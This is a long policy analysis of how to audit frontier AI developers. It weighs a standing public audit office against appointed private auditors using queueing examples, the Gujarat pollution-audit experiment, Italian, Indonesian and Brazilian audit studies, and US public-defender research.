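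The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that audits vary a lot in length, and that the office does them one at a time in order of arrival. W is the long-run average of the wait plus the audit. The formula holds only if λ is below μ, because otherwise the backlog grows forever.

If the hypothetical $12 million office can finish 12 audits a year, an audit takes a month on average. With no queue, a developer would have its report in a month.

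| Requests a year | Average time from request to report | Office's cost per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | $2.40 million |
| 8 | 3 months | $1.90 million |
| 9 | 4 months | $1.73 million |
| 10 | 6 months | $1.60 million |
| 11 | 12 months | $1.49 million |

The last two requests triple the time, from four months to twelve, because an office that is almost always busy has no spare weeks to catch up after a long audit. If an appointed auditor always needs three months and costs $1.6 million, the office is faster below eight requests a year but cheaper only above ten. With these figures, the office is never both faster and cheaper, and between eight and ten requests it is slower and more expensive. It could be both faster and cheaper only if something else changed, for example if contracts and vetting pushed the appointed auditor's time above six months.

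The office can finish audits faster by hiring more people than it usually needs. If the capacity to do one audit a year costs $1 million, an office able to finish 16 audits a year would handle ten requests a year in an average of two months each, at $2.0 million per audit. The developer gets its report a month earlier than from the appointed auditor, and the audit costs $0.4 million more. That may be worth paying when a release depends on the report, but not for a yearly check of governance.

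Most of these assumptions would not hold for real audits. Audits that follow a set procedure vary less in length, which shortens the queue. If every audit took exactly a month, an office with nine requests a year would take an average of two and a half months from request to finished audit, and it would stay faster than appointed auditors up to 9.6 requests a year. Developers can also give notice of a release, so an office can plan ahead. But developers racing each other tend to release models close together, which bunches requests and lengthens the queue. An office can put urgent audits first, but then the others wait longer.

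Larger offices can complete audits much faster. If two national offices can each finish 12 audits a year and each get nine requests, an audit takes four months on average, including the wait. If they merged into one office that worked twice as fast, it would take two months, because staff in one country would no longer sit idle while the other had a backlog. This gain depends on staff being able to do each other's work. If the merged office had only one biosecurity specialist, there would still be a queue for that specialist.

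The appointed auditor's fixed three months is the least realistic number in the comparison, because it holds only if a suitable firm is always free. Freedman counted only a few dozen organisations in the whole field, and when several developers want the same team, some have to wait. Stein and colleagues expect public appointment to add further delay because of tendering. They propose approving a pool of experts in advance and signing framework agreements with them, so that most of the paperwork is finished before anyone requests an audit. They also suggest that a public body keep some spare capacity of its own, though they explicitly assume that private auditors can expand faster than public bodies.

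### Finding flaws and reporting them

A fast, cheap audit isn't worth much if the auditor misses the flaws or leaves them out of the report. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of a company audit as the probability, in the market's judgement, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

quality = P(find) × P(report, if found)

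Suppose team A finds 70% of serious flaws and reports 70% of those it finds, while team B finds 60% and reports 90%. Team A's quality is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and team B's is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so team B produces the better audit even though it finds fewer flaws. If team A still found 70% of serious flaws, it would have to report about 77% of those to match team B.

Expertise can't be the only criterion for choosing an auditor, because a former employee of the developer may be the best person to find a flaw but also the most reluctant to publish it.

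DeAngelo's definition suits readers of an audit report, who learn nothing whether the auditor missed a flaw or kept quiet about it. For safety, the two failures can have different effects. An auditor who finds a hole in a safeguard and tells only the developer has misled the public, but the developer may fix the hole. If the auditor never finds it, nobody fixes it. An auditor who is technically skilled but reluctant to disclose flaws publicly could therefore be useful as a consultant to the developer, though not as a source of assurance for anyone else.

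Independence mostly affects the second probability. Take an auditor who has found a serious flaw and is thinking only about money. Let V be the value of future work from the client and r the amount by which reporting the flaw lowers the chance of getting that work. Let q be the chance that somebody later exposes the auditor's silence, and P the cost of being exposed. Keeping quiet pays if:

rV > qP

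If future work is worth $2 million to an auditor and a critical report lowers the chance of getting it by 30 percentage points, reporting honestly costs the auditor an expected $600,000. If a dishonest report has a 10% chance of being exposed, exposure must cost the auditor more than $6 million for honesty to pay. In Illinois, where the law doesn't penalise auditors for wrong findings, that cost would have to come from lost reputation or lawsuits.

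DeAngelo expected large audit firms to do better here, because a firm with many clients has more to lose if one bad audit drives the others away. In AI there may be too few clients for this to work. Even a specialist firm that audited six developers for equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, above the 10% and 15% limits in other professions. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would avoid this problem, but it would need to acquire the technical skill.

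The hope of being rehired can make auditors more thorough if a regulator appoints them and rewards thoroughness. Reporting a flaw then raises their chance of more work, and r becomes negative. Stein and colleagues distinguish auditors whom the audited company selects, who are lenient in order to be selected again, from auditors whom a public body appoints, who have a reason to do good work. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a version of this idea on pollution auditors. But the regulator has to be able to recognise good work. If it never rechecks anything, it may rehire whoever causes the least trouble.

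Salaried auditors at a standing office don't depend on the next contract, which removes the most obvious reason for leniency. They may still have some reason to be lenient, because a developer might offer one of them a job. Stein and colleagues list this as a threat to the independence of public staff, together with corruption and political pressure. The prospect of a job at a frontier developer could matter more to someone on a government salary than a repeat contract matters to an audit firm.

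Auditors can also be captured without any financial motive. Staff who spend years with the same developer come to rely on its engineers for explanations, and may start to share their view of which risks are serious. They also have past decisions to defend. An auditor who accepted a safety case in March and finds in September that part of it was wrong has to admit their own mistake as well as report the developer's. These problems can arise in any long relationship, including one with an outside firm that the developer rehires every year.

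So the same long relationship that makes an auditor better at finding flaws may make the auditor less willing to report them. Learning is probably fastest in the first year or two, while capture can keep growing, which suggests that a new auditor would eventually do better, though we can't work out from theory when. Rotation also adds to the cost, because each new auditor has to be brought up to speed. In the invented example, the cost of an appointed audit would go back up from $1.0 million to $1.6 million. A standing office can reduce the trade-off by moving staff between developers, since they keep their general skills even though they lose the benefit of knowing the first developer's systems. An audit firm with several developers as clients could do the same.

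### Two arguments about AI

Stein et al. and Brundage et al. would both let private auditors check a developer's governance under public oversight, but they disagree about who should run the most critical tests of models.

Stein and colleagues base their case for public bodies on nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. They scored each industry on factors such as how severe and uncertain its risks are, how hard it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is, and compared the scores with how much of the auditing public bodies do. Public involvement was greatest for cybersecurity at nuclear plants and for aircraft safety, while private auditors did most of the auditing for radio devices and company accounts. They argue that critical AI tests resemble the nuclear and aviation cases, so public bodies should take a direct part in those tests. They treat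 efficiency as secondary, but give it more weight where the risks are lower or the number of audits is high.

Stein and colleagues didn't measure how well the regimes worked, so they have to assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. But public bodies may audit dangerous industries for historical or political reasons, and private auditors might have done it better. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against deferring to a manufacturer and letting it certify its own work. Those crashes happened under the American aviation regime, one of the two that Stein and colleagues use as a model for public involvement.

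Some of the scores are rough too. Stein and colleagues measured public concern about a risk by counting Google News results, and the uncertainty of a risk partly by counting pages of technical standards. On their scale from 1 to 3, nuclear cybersecurity averages 2.66 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI scores anywhere from 1.7, which is closer to accounting, to 2.86, which is above nuclear cybersecurity. The comparison is therefore a reason to support public testing mainly for people who already believe that the risks from AI are severe.

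Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditing partly because the field moves fast and governments have trouble recruiting experts. They also argue that governments will already control regulation, enforcement and national security policy, so if they did most of the auditing too, one institution would hold too much power over AI. Private auditors would spread that power among organisations that have different incentives and fail in different ways.

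Their evidence on skill is too weak to support their argument. They themselves credit pre-deployment tests by the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This shows that public staff can do useful technical work on frontier models, though not that a government could audit every frontier developer. Their plan also weakens the link between private auditing and short appointments. They want auditors to combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. A firm that did all this for one developer would have to stay for years, and would face much the same risk of capture as a standing office.

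Each paper contains material for a good reply to the other, though neither was written as one. Stein and colleagues could say that government supervision of private auditors doesn't remove the shortage of experts, because officials would still need to know a lot about bioweapons tests to judge whether a firm's test was adequate. They also say that public bodies have generally managed to build the skills they needed, even when competing with private employers, and estimate that more than 70% of the auditing staff at the US Food and Drug Administration are technical specialists. In several of the industries they studied, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information, which allowed them to write standard guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. On this view, the move towards private auditing of critical AI risks should come once there are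 settled tests to hand over.

Auditing by several private firms may not disperse power very much if they all depend on the same few developers, because whoever chooses the auditors can influence all of them. Brundage and colleagues recognize this and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. But as long as developers choose and pay the auditors, the public has little reason to prefer several of them to one independent office.

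Brundage and colleagues have a strong reply on speed, because Stein and colleagues themselves assume that public bodies expand slowly. If releases suddenly doubled, an office that was already busy would fall behind, and the government would be under pressure to delay every developer or check models less thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues could also say that a single office's mistakes are harder to contain. If its standard test for cyberattack skills misses something, it will miss it in every developer's model, whereas firms with different methods might catch each other's errors. And a government that wanted to punish one developer, or help another, could do so more easily through its own audit office than through firms it only accredits. Stein and colleagues list political interference as an exception to public bodies' independence, but they don't account for it in their recommendation.

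The strength of the two replies depends partly on the number of audits. Slow expansion matters less when there are few developers and few major releases, and Stein and colleagues say that public bodies might cope partly because the industry is concentrated. The argument from speed is much stronger if there are many developers, or if every significant change to a model requires a new audit.

A public body could also pick private auditors from an approved pool according to their expertise, an arrangement that neither paper rules out. Stein and colleagues suggest such a pool and rate publicly appointed auditors as potentially highly independent, though they warn that many have conflicts of interest in practice, for example because they also do consulting work. This arrangement would provide the variety of private firms that Brundage and colleagues want, and auditors hoping to be rehired would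 have a reason to report flaws. Its weakness is that appointing an auditor takes time, and the framework agreements would have to keep that delay short.

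## Randomised experiments on choosing and paying auditors

Researchers have tested something close to the pool of publicly appointed private auditors that Stein and colleagues suggest, but with factories instead of AI developers. In 2009 and 2010, they worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to stop about half of a group of factories from choosing their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors reported far more truthfully once the factories no longer chose or paid them, and that the factories then polluted less.

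### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began to require a yearly outside audit of factories with high pollution potential, because the regulator's inspections did not seem to be enforcing the standards. Each factory hired and paid its auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits. The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent its report to the factory and the regulator.

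The rules were strict on paper. Every team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. Illinois has no such limit or penalty for its AI auditors.

The safeguards failed anyway. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories both said as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees would buy a report. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review, so a dishonest auditor had little to fear.

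### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.

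In the second year the researchers added pay for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. If an auditor reported 140 units, the back-check found 240 and s was 100, the gap would be −1. The researchers averaged the gaps for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

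Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the ordinary system. Auditors there didn't expect this, and the results had no effect on their pay. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured again at 408 factories across both groups, whether or not they had filed an audit.

### More truthful reports and less pollution

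Auditors under the ordinary system tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, they reported 7% of factories as above the limit, while back-checks found that 59% were. The table covers all the pollutants and is derived from the study's regression estimates.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
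| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference, or false reports of compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Some remained, since auditors still placed 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, compared with only 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new one. Because the comparison was within firms, better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the difference. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, and the new system gave them a reason to do it and report what they found. Better incentives might achieve less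 in AI, where auditing skill is scarce.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner wastewater. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the ordinary system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those factories had long records of violations.

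The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The pattern of penalties probably explains why. The regulator ordered a factory's utilities cut off or threatened to close it in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A truthful report gave a factory a reason to clean up if a heavy penalty was likely to follow. Likewise, truthful audits of AI developers may change little if the penalties are small compared with the developers' revenue.

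In both years, roughly 30% of the factories in each group filed no audit report, and the new system made no clear difference to that share. Changing who picks the auditor doesn't help if a company can avoid the audit altogether.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution equipment, and produced benefits worth $7,300 per factory. But they couldn't measure all the costs of cutting pollution, and the benefits depend on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does.

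The experiment is strong evidence against letting the audited company choose and pay its auditor. It's not evidence for a standing office, because private firms did the audits in both groups. The auditors also measured a fixed list of pollutants with standard methods, whereas AI auditors often have to work out what to look for first.

### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes together and had too few factories to test each one separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory and still write a false report. With back-checks alone, factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would still have a reason to skip them.

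There are some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. All the auditors became eligible at the same time, though, so there was no randomised comparison. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at factories under the ordinary system after a back-check on one of their clients.

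The closest test of selection by itself comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' budgets. Starting in December 2012, a reform replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw from a list, but left the auditors' tasks and the national rules on their pay unchanged. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, so the timing wasn't randomised, but mayors couldn't change it. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that hadn't switched yet.

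After the switch, towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20%, mostly because towns taxed property they had missed before. The share of auditors who got a second term fell from 57% to 1%. The effects were larger in towns where the last auditor chosen by the mayor was in a first term and could still hope for a second, which fits the theory that auditors go easy on clients who can rehire them.

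The Italian results suggest that taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party helps even without back-checks or bonuses. But the study measured changes in towns' budgets, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. Italian auditors also advise the towns they audit, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice.

Vannutelli reports in a later summary that the benefits also increased with the auditor's expertise. A purely random draw can therefore reduce audit quality if the list includes weak auditors. Italy limited this problem by requiring auditors of larger towns to have more experience, and AI audits could similarly draw only from teams qualified to test the risk in question.

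### Sending government auditors at random

In other experiments, the auditors worked for the government. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where government auditors normally checked 4% of projects. In randomly chosen villages, the chance of an audit rose to 100%. Olken measured missing money by comparing the villages' official accounts with engineers' independent estimates of the prices and quantities of everything used in each road. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points.

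Silicon Flatirons' *Controlling Corruption* reports that the auditors came from the agency that already monitored the programme, an agency that many people considered corrupt. So even a standing office with a poor reputation can be useful if people know it will audit them.

Olken also tried getting villagers more involved in monitoring the projects, which had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that villagers' involvement reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in villages that had one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor a project if they expect the government to do it. If the same happened in AI, a new audit requirement would add less scrutiny overall, because other people would do less checking of their own.

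A lottery decided which Brazilian municipalities would have their use of federal funds audited. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* reports a sample of 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is relative to the corruption that would otherwise have occurred, so it isn't comparable with Olken's eight percentage points. Using a model of how politicians respond to audits, Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to fear of consequences other than losing an election. As in Gujarat, audits seem to have worked mainly where people expected to face consequences for what the auditors found.

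Both studies compare more government auditing with less. They show that salaried auditors can change behaviour, but a private firm might have done just as well if its audits had been equally certain.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, which involved the same regulator and ran at the same time as the audit experiment. Doubling the rate of the regulator's own inspections at some factories raised compliance only slightly. The two results don't show that private auditors are better than public inspectors, because this experiment changed how often inspectors came, while the audit experiment changed what auditors gained from telling the truth.

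The extra inspections also went to factories at random, whereas the regulator normally targets the factories it expects to be dirtiest. It may inspect those ten times a year, while half of all factories get less than one visit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator has poor information about pollution. This gives some support to a standing office, which can build up knowledge of where to look. A central pool could use that knowledge too, if an office chose the models that most needed an audit and their auditors were drawn at random.

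### What a central pool for model audits would need

According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the original study, Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version of the new system in 2012, with random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic experts. The system took effect in January 2015. In August 2025, India's central government issued national rules that include random assignment of environmental auditors. These auditors supplement the regulators' own monitoring. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* lists the supply of independent auditors among the factors that will decide whether the rules work.

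Finding enough auditors would be harder for AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it needed. Italy had more than 150,000 accountants authorised to do audits, and it needed a long list because about 20% of the auditors drawn first turned the job down. AI has only the few dozen organisations that Freedman counted. Suppose 30 of them join a pool and eight can test for biological risks. If three of those eight have business ties to the developer and two are busy, only three are left to draw from. A lenient report still wouldn't improve a team's chance of being drawn again, but the team might hope for consulting work from the developer, so the pool would need to restrict that as well.

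A randomly assigned auditor can also stay with the same client for several audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning a client's books takes a lot of work. At the release rate Gomez and colleagues give, a two-year assignment would cover six or seven major releases by one developer, so the team would do its start-up work only once.

The Gujarat experiment also offers little guidance on who should pay for the pool, because the researchers raised the money for it themselves. The obvious source is a levy on developers, like the administrative fee in Illinois. At the price Brundage and colleagues give for an engagement of a few weeks to a few months, twenty audits a year would cost $6 million to $12 million. Repeating a fifth of the work might add $1.2 million to $2.4 million, if it cost as much as the original. A flat fee was reasonable for similar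 factories, but AI audits differ so much in depth that a single price would reward whoever did the least. The pool would need separate fees for different kinds of audit.

Back-checks need skilled people who don't compete with the auditors. Gujarat used engineering colleges, which were certified to audit a different class of factories. For AI, a public institute could do the back-checks, or a few private teams could do them and stay out of the auditor pool, though that would leave fewer auditors to choose from. Duflo and colleagues also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period than their two-year experiment, which is a real risk in AI because many people in the field know each other.

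The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, with the same safeguard settings, or the second team would be checking a different system. Even then, a back-check of an open-ended search is hard to interpret. If the second team finds a way around a safeguard that the first team didn't report, the first team may have hidden it, searched carelessly or been unlucky.

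Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hires the monitor secretly makes a random change and checks whether the monitor reports it. The pool could ask a developer's engineers to weaken a filter in a test copy of the model, keep the change secret from the auditors, and count how many teams report it. This would measure both parts of DeAngelo's definition of quality. The planted flaws would have to be about as hard to find as real ones, and the engineers would have to keep the secret even when their employer wants the auditor to do well.

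## Salaried and appointed professionals given the same kind of case

None of the studies from India, Italy, Indonesia and Brazil compared salaried auditors with appointed ones doing the same job. Criminal courts in the United States allow a similar comparison between lawyers. A defendant who can't afford a lawyer has a constitutional right to one at public expense, and many courts provide them in two ways. Some defendants get a public defender, a salaried lawyer in an office that does only this work. Others get a private lawyer whom the court appoints and pays for that one case. The choice between permanent staff and case-by-case appointments is the same as for auditors, although these lawyers defend people rather than audit companies.

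Comparing the two groups' results directly would usually mislead, because their cases differ. A defender's office generally can't represent two people accused of the same crime, since one may want to blame the other. Some defendants also later find the money to hire their own lawyer. In a few places, though, defendants get one kind of lawyer or the other by chance or something close to it.

### Murder cases in Philadelphia

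In April 1993 Philadelphia's courts began assigning every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a non-profit with salaried staff that works under contract to the county. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) followed 3,157 of these defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The courts had assigned 480 of them to the Defender Association and 2,677 to appointed lawyers.

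Many defendants then changed lawyers. By the formal arraignment, an early hearing on the charges, only 59.2% of those sent to the defenders still had one, and 15.5% of the others had moved to one. Anderson and Heaton couldn't just compare the people each kind of lawyer ended up with, because defendants in the most serious trouble might have been the likeliest to switch. They compared the two groups as the clerk had first divided them, and then scaled up the difference to allow for the switching:

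effect of a defender = (difference in outcome) / (difference in share with a defender)

Of the defendants sent to the defenders, 19.5% got a life sentence, compared with 26.2% of those sent to appointed lawyers. The effect is therefore (19.5 − 26.2) / (59.2 − 15.5) = −0.153, or about 15 percentage points fewer life sentences. After Anderson and Heaton controlled for the charges and the defendant's record, the estimate was 16 points, a 62% reduction. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 25 points, but even 7 points is a big difference in a state where a life sentence carried no chance of parole.

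Defenders also cut the time a client could expect to spend in prison by 2.6 years, or 24%. They made no clear difference to whether clients were convicted of any charge. Their clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty to at least some charges. Anderson and Heaton suggest, as one possible explanation, that defenders persuaded clients to admit to lesser crimes, while appointed lawyers took similar cases to trial and lost.

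The other headline result, a 19% lower rate of murder convictions, is weaker. It isn't statistically significant without the control variables, or after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Death sentences were too rare to draw any conclusion about them.

When Anderson and Heaton ignored the lottery and used the conventional method on the same defendants, comparing them by the lawyer they actually had and adjusting for visible differences, their estimate of the reduction in life sentences fell from 16 points to 5. Several older studies used similar methods and found little difference between defenders and appointed lawyers, so they may have missed a real gap.

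James Anderson had worked in another unit of the Defender Association from 1996 to 2004. This could hardly have affected the court records, but it is a reason for caution about the study's explanations, which rest largely on interviews.

### Smaller gaps in other courts

Federal courts also divide these cases between salaried defenders and a panel of private lawyers paid by the hour. Iyengar (2007), in *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel*, tested whether the division was random by checking whether defendants' age, race, sex or alleged offence predicted which kind of lawyer they got. Iyengar dropped the districts and years that failed the test, which left about 45,000 cases from 1997 to 2001. About 97% of defendants were convicted whichever kind of lawyer they had, and a panel lawyer raised the chance of conviction by only 0.3 percentage points. But clients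 of panel lawyers got sentences five to eight months longer, depending on the method of calculation.

San Francisco doesn't assign lawyers by lottery, but its public defender's office avoids representing more than one person in a case, so the others usually get private lawyers. Shem-Tov (2022), in *Make or Buy?*, compared 7,164 defendants with others accused over the same incident, which holds constant the police work and most of the evidence. The office's clients were 3.8 percentage points less likely to be convicted and 1.8 points (22%) less likely to go to prison, according to California Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Are Public Defenders Better at Indigent Defense than Court-Appointed Attorneys?* The differences were larger in serious cases.

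The weak point is that a defender chose which of the accused to represent after spending about an hour with the police reports and the defendants. A defender who picked the most promising client would get better results without being a better lawyer. Shem-Tov found that the choice was unrelated to the defendants' age, race, criminal record or charges, which makes such selection unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

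| Study | How private lawyers got the case and their pay | Effect of a defender on convictions | Effect of a defender on average sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Heaton, Philadelphia murder cases | A judge chose them; flat fee, plus daily pay at trial | No clear difference in guilt on any charge | 31% shorter, counting life as 40 years |
| Iyengar, federal courts | Usually by turn from a vetted panel; hourly pay | 0.3 points lower | 16% shorter |
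| Shem-Tov, San Francisco | By turn from a bar association's list; guidelines call for pay similar to a defender's | 3.8 points lower | 10% shorter |

The gap in sentences is smallest where the private lawyers had the best terms. In San Francisco they didn't depend on a judge's favour and were supposed to earn about as much as defenders, whereas in Philadelphia a judge chose them and the pay was poor. Three places are too few to prove that the terms caused the difference, especially as lawyers may matter more in murder cases than in ordinary ones. Still, the pattern suggests that comparing a good office with a badly run appointment system exaggerates the office's advantage.

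Appointed lawyers did better in one important category, federal immigration cases. Iyengar found that their clients' expected sentences in these cases were about two and a half months shorter than those of defenders' clients, though in weapons cases their clients' sentences were about 17 months longer. An average can therefore hide kinds of work for which the appointed professional is the better choice.

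### Fees that reward the wrong work

Philadelphia paid an appointed lawyer a flat $1,333 to prepare a murder case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial. It also paid up to $400 a day for the trial itself after the first half-day. A lawyer could therefore earn as much from five full days in court as from all the preparation. Anderson and Heaton cite a median of 436 hours of preparation in federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but didn't. A Philadelphia lawyer who prepared for that long would have earned less than $5 an hour for it. Appointed lawyers thus had a reason to prepare little and go to trial often, which fits the lower rate of guilty pleas among their clients.

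A different flat fee had the opposite effect in Bexar County, Texas, which relies almost entirely on appointed lawyers, and rewarded quick pleas. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2018) gives the example of a $500 fee for a guilty plea. The typical private rate was $200 an hour, so a lawyer who spent more than two and a half hours on the case would have earned more from a private client. *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes this incentive to finish cases quickly as common across the United States.

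Paying by the hour creates a different problem. Federal panel lawyers, who for years earned more per hour in court than outside it, took about 20 days longer to finish a case than salaried defenders and settled fewer cases. They cost less per hour, but Iyengar estimates that the extra hours and trials made them $5,800 more expensive per case, or about $61 million a year for the government. The estimate leaves out defenders' benefits, recruitment and idle time, which are among the main fixed costs of a standing office, so it isn't good evidence that the office was cheaper overall.

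An AI audit contract could create similar problems. A firm on a fixed price gains by stopping once it has enough for a report, while a firm on a daily rate gains by continuing after the useful work is done. Better contract terms may help. Bexar County had offered flat fees mainly for guilty pleas. In 2009 it began to offer them for dismissals too, so a lawyer who got a case dismissed no longer had to justify each hour to a judge. Clients' results improved slightly afterwards. Agan and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, but it shows why the events that trigger payment matter as well as the amount. An audit contract that paid extra for a finished safety report, but not for following up a suspicious result, would discourage the follow-up.

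A salary avoids these distortions, but in Hart and colleagues' model it also gives employees little reason to improve quality. In Philadelphia, at least, salaried lawyers seem to have prepared more thoroughly than contractors. The contractors' shortcuts apparently did more harm than any loss of motivation among the salaried defenders.

### Weaker lawyers or less effort

A better selection process could close the gap if it exists because weaker lawyers take appointments, but if good lawyers do less for appointed clients, the process would have to change their incentives. Agan and colleagues could separate these explanations because many Bexar County lawyers had both clients the county assigned to them and clients who hired them privately. The comparison doesn't include public defenders.

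Clients with an assigned lawyer were 50% more likely to be convicted than clients who hired their own. Differences in the cases explained between a third and a half of the gaps in outcomes, and differences between the lawyers explained at most another third. Much of the rest arose because the same lawyers got worse results for assigned clients than for private ones in the same year. They finished assigned cases 13% faster, and in a survey local lawyers reported holding fewer hearings, filing fewer motions and working fewer hours on assigned cases. Assigning clients the type of lawyer that similar clients hired made little difference.

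Similarly, in the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more truthfully at factories under the new system than at factories that chose and paid them. In both cases, no one could tell from a professional's ability whether a particular client or factory would get good work. An approved list of AI auditors would have the same limitation, because a firm could keep its accreditation while putting its best people on well-paid consulting and sending juniors to the audits that a regulator assigned.

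Lawyers' backgrounds matter too. San Francisco's defenders had more court experience than the private lawyers and had gone to higher-ranked universities. In three federal districts, Iyengar found that experience, law school, pay and caseload together accounted for the whole gap in convictions. Accounting for them also reduced the gap in sentence length from nearly seven months to 2.6. But these characteristics tend to occur together, and some of the apparent effect of experience may reflect the kind of person who chooses to become a defender.

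A study by Abrams and Yoon better isolates the effect of experience because cases were randomly assigned among the salaried defenders of a single office in Nevada. Each extra year of experience reduced sentences by 1.7%. Anderson and Heaton point out that, at that rate, more than 18 extra years of experience would be needed to match the difference in sentences between defenders and appointed lawyers in Philadelphia. Experience is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for that difference.

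The recruitment advantage may also be reversed in AI. Federal defenders earned more on average than panel lawyers for similar work, and their jobs were sought after. An AI audit office on government salaries would have to compete for staff with private audit firms and the developers. Iyengar also warns that a defender's office might lose its advantage if it expanded a lot, because it would have to hire less selectively. A standing office that starts with 20 excellent people could have the same trouble growing to 200.

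### Colleagues, investigators and the appointing judge

The homicide unit in Philadelphia had about ten lawyers, three investigators and three specialists who researched a defendant's life for evidence that might reduce the sentence. Two lawyers worked on every case from the start, and the unit could hire an expert witness from its own budget. Most appointed lawyers worked alone. They had to ask a judge for money to hire experts and investigators, and judges sometimes refused.

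Working alone also made it harder to notice mistakes. One appointed lawyer told Anderson and Heaton about "defense lawyer syndrome", where lawyers come to believe their case is much stronger than it is. A colleague who challenges that belief early may prevent a hopeless trial. Other appointed lawyers denied being isolated and said they discussed cases with friends at the courthouse.

Shared resources are a strong argument for using an organisation, but it doesn't have to be a standing office. A county could give appointed lawyers a common fund for investigators and require them to work in teams, as Anderson and Heaton suggest. Most AI auditors already work for firms or non-profits with several specialists, so they wouldn't have the disadvantages of a lawyer who works alone. The closest equivalent to that lawyer would be an individual expert whom a developer hires for a few weeks, with no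 engineer to check the test setup.

Philadelphia's way of appointing defense lawyers had a problem that most proposals for AI auditing overlook. The judge who appointed the lawyer wasn't the defendant's opponent, so the lawyer was independent on paper. But the county paid appointed lawyers from the courts' overall budget, and judges had crowded schedules, so a lawyer who asked for experts, filed many motions and fought every point used up court time and money. Some interviewees thought that lawyers held back to get more appointments. In earlier years, judges had openly used appointments to reward political supporters. At least one appointed lawyer denied that any of this affected the work.

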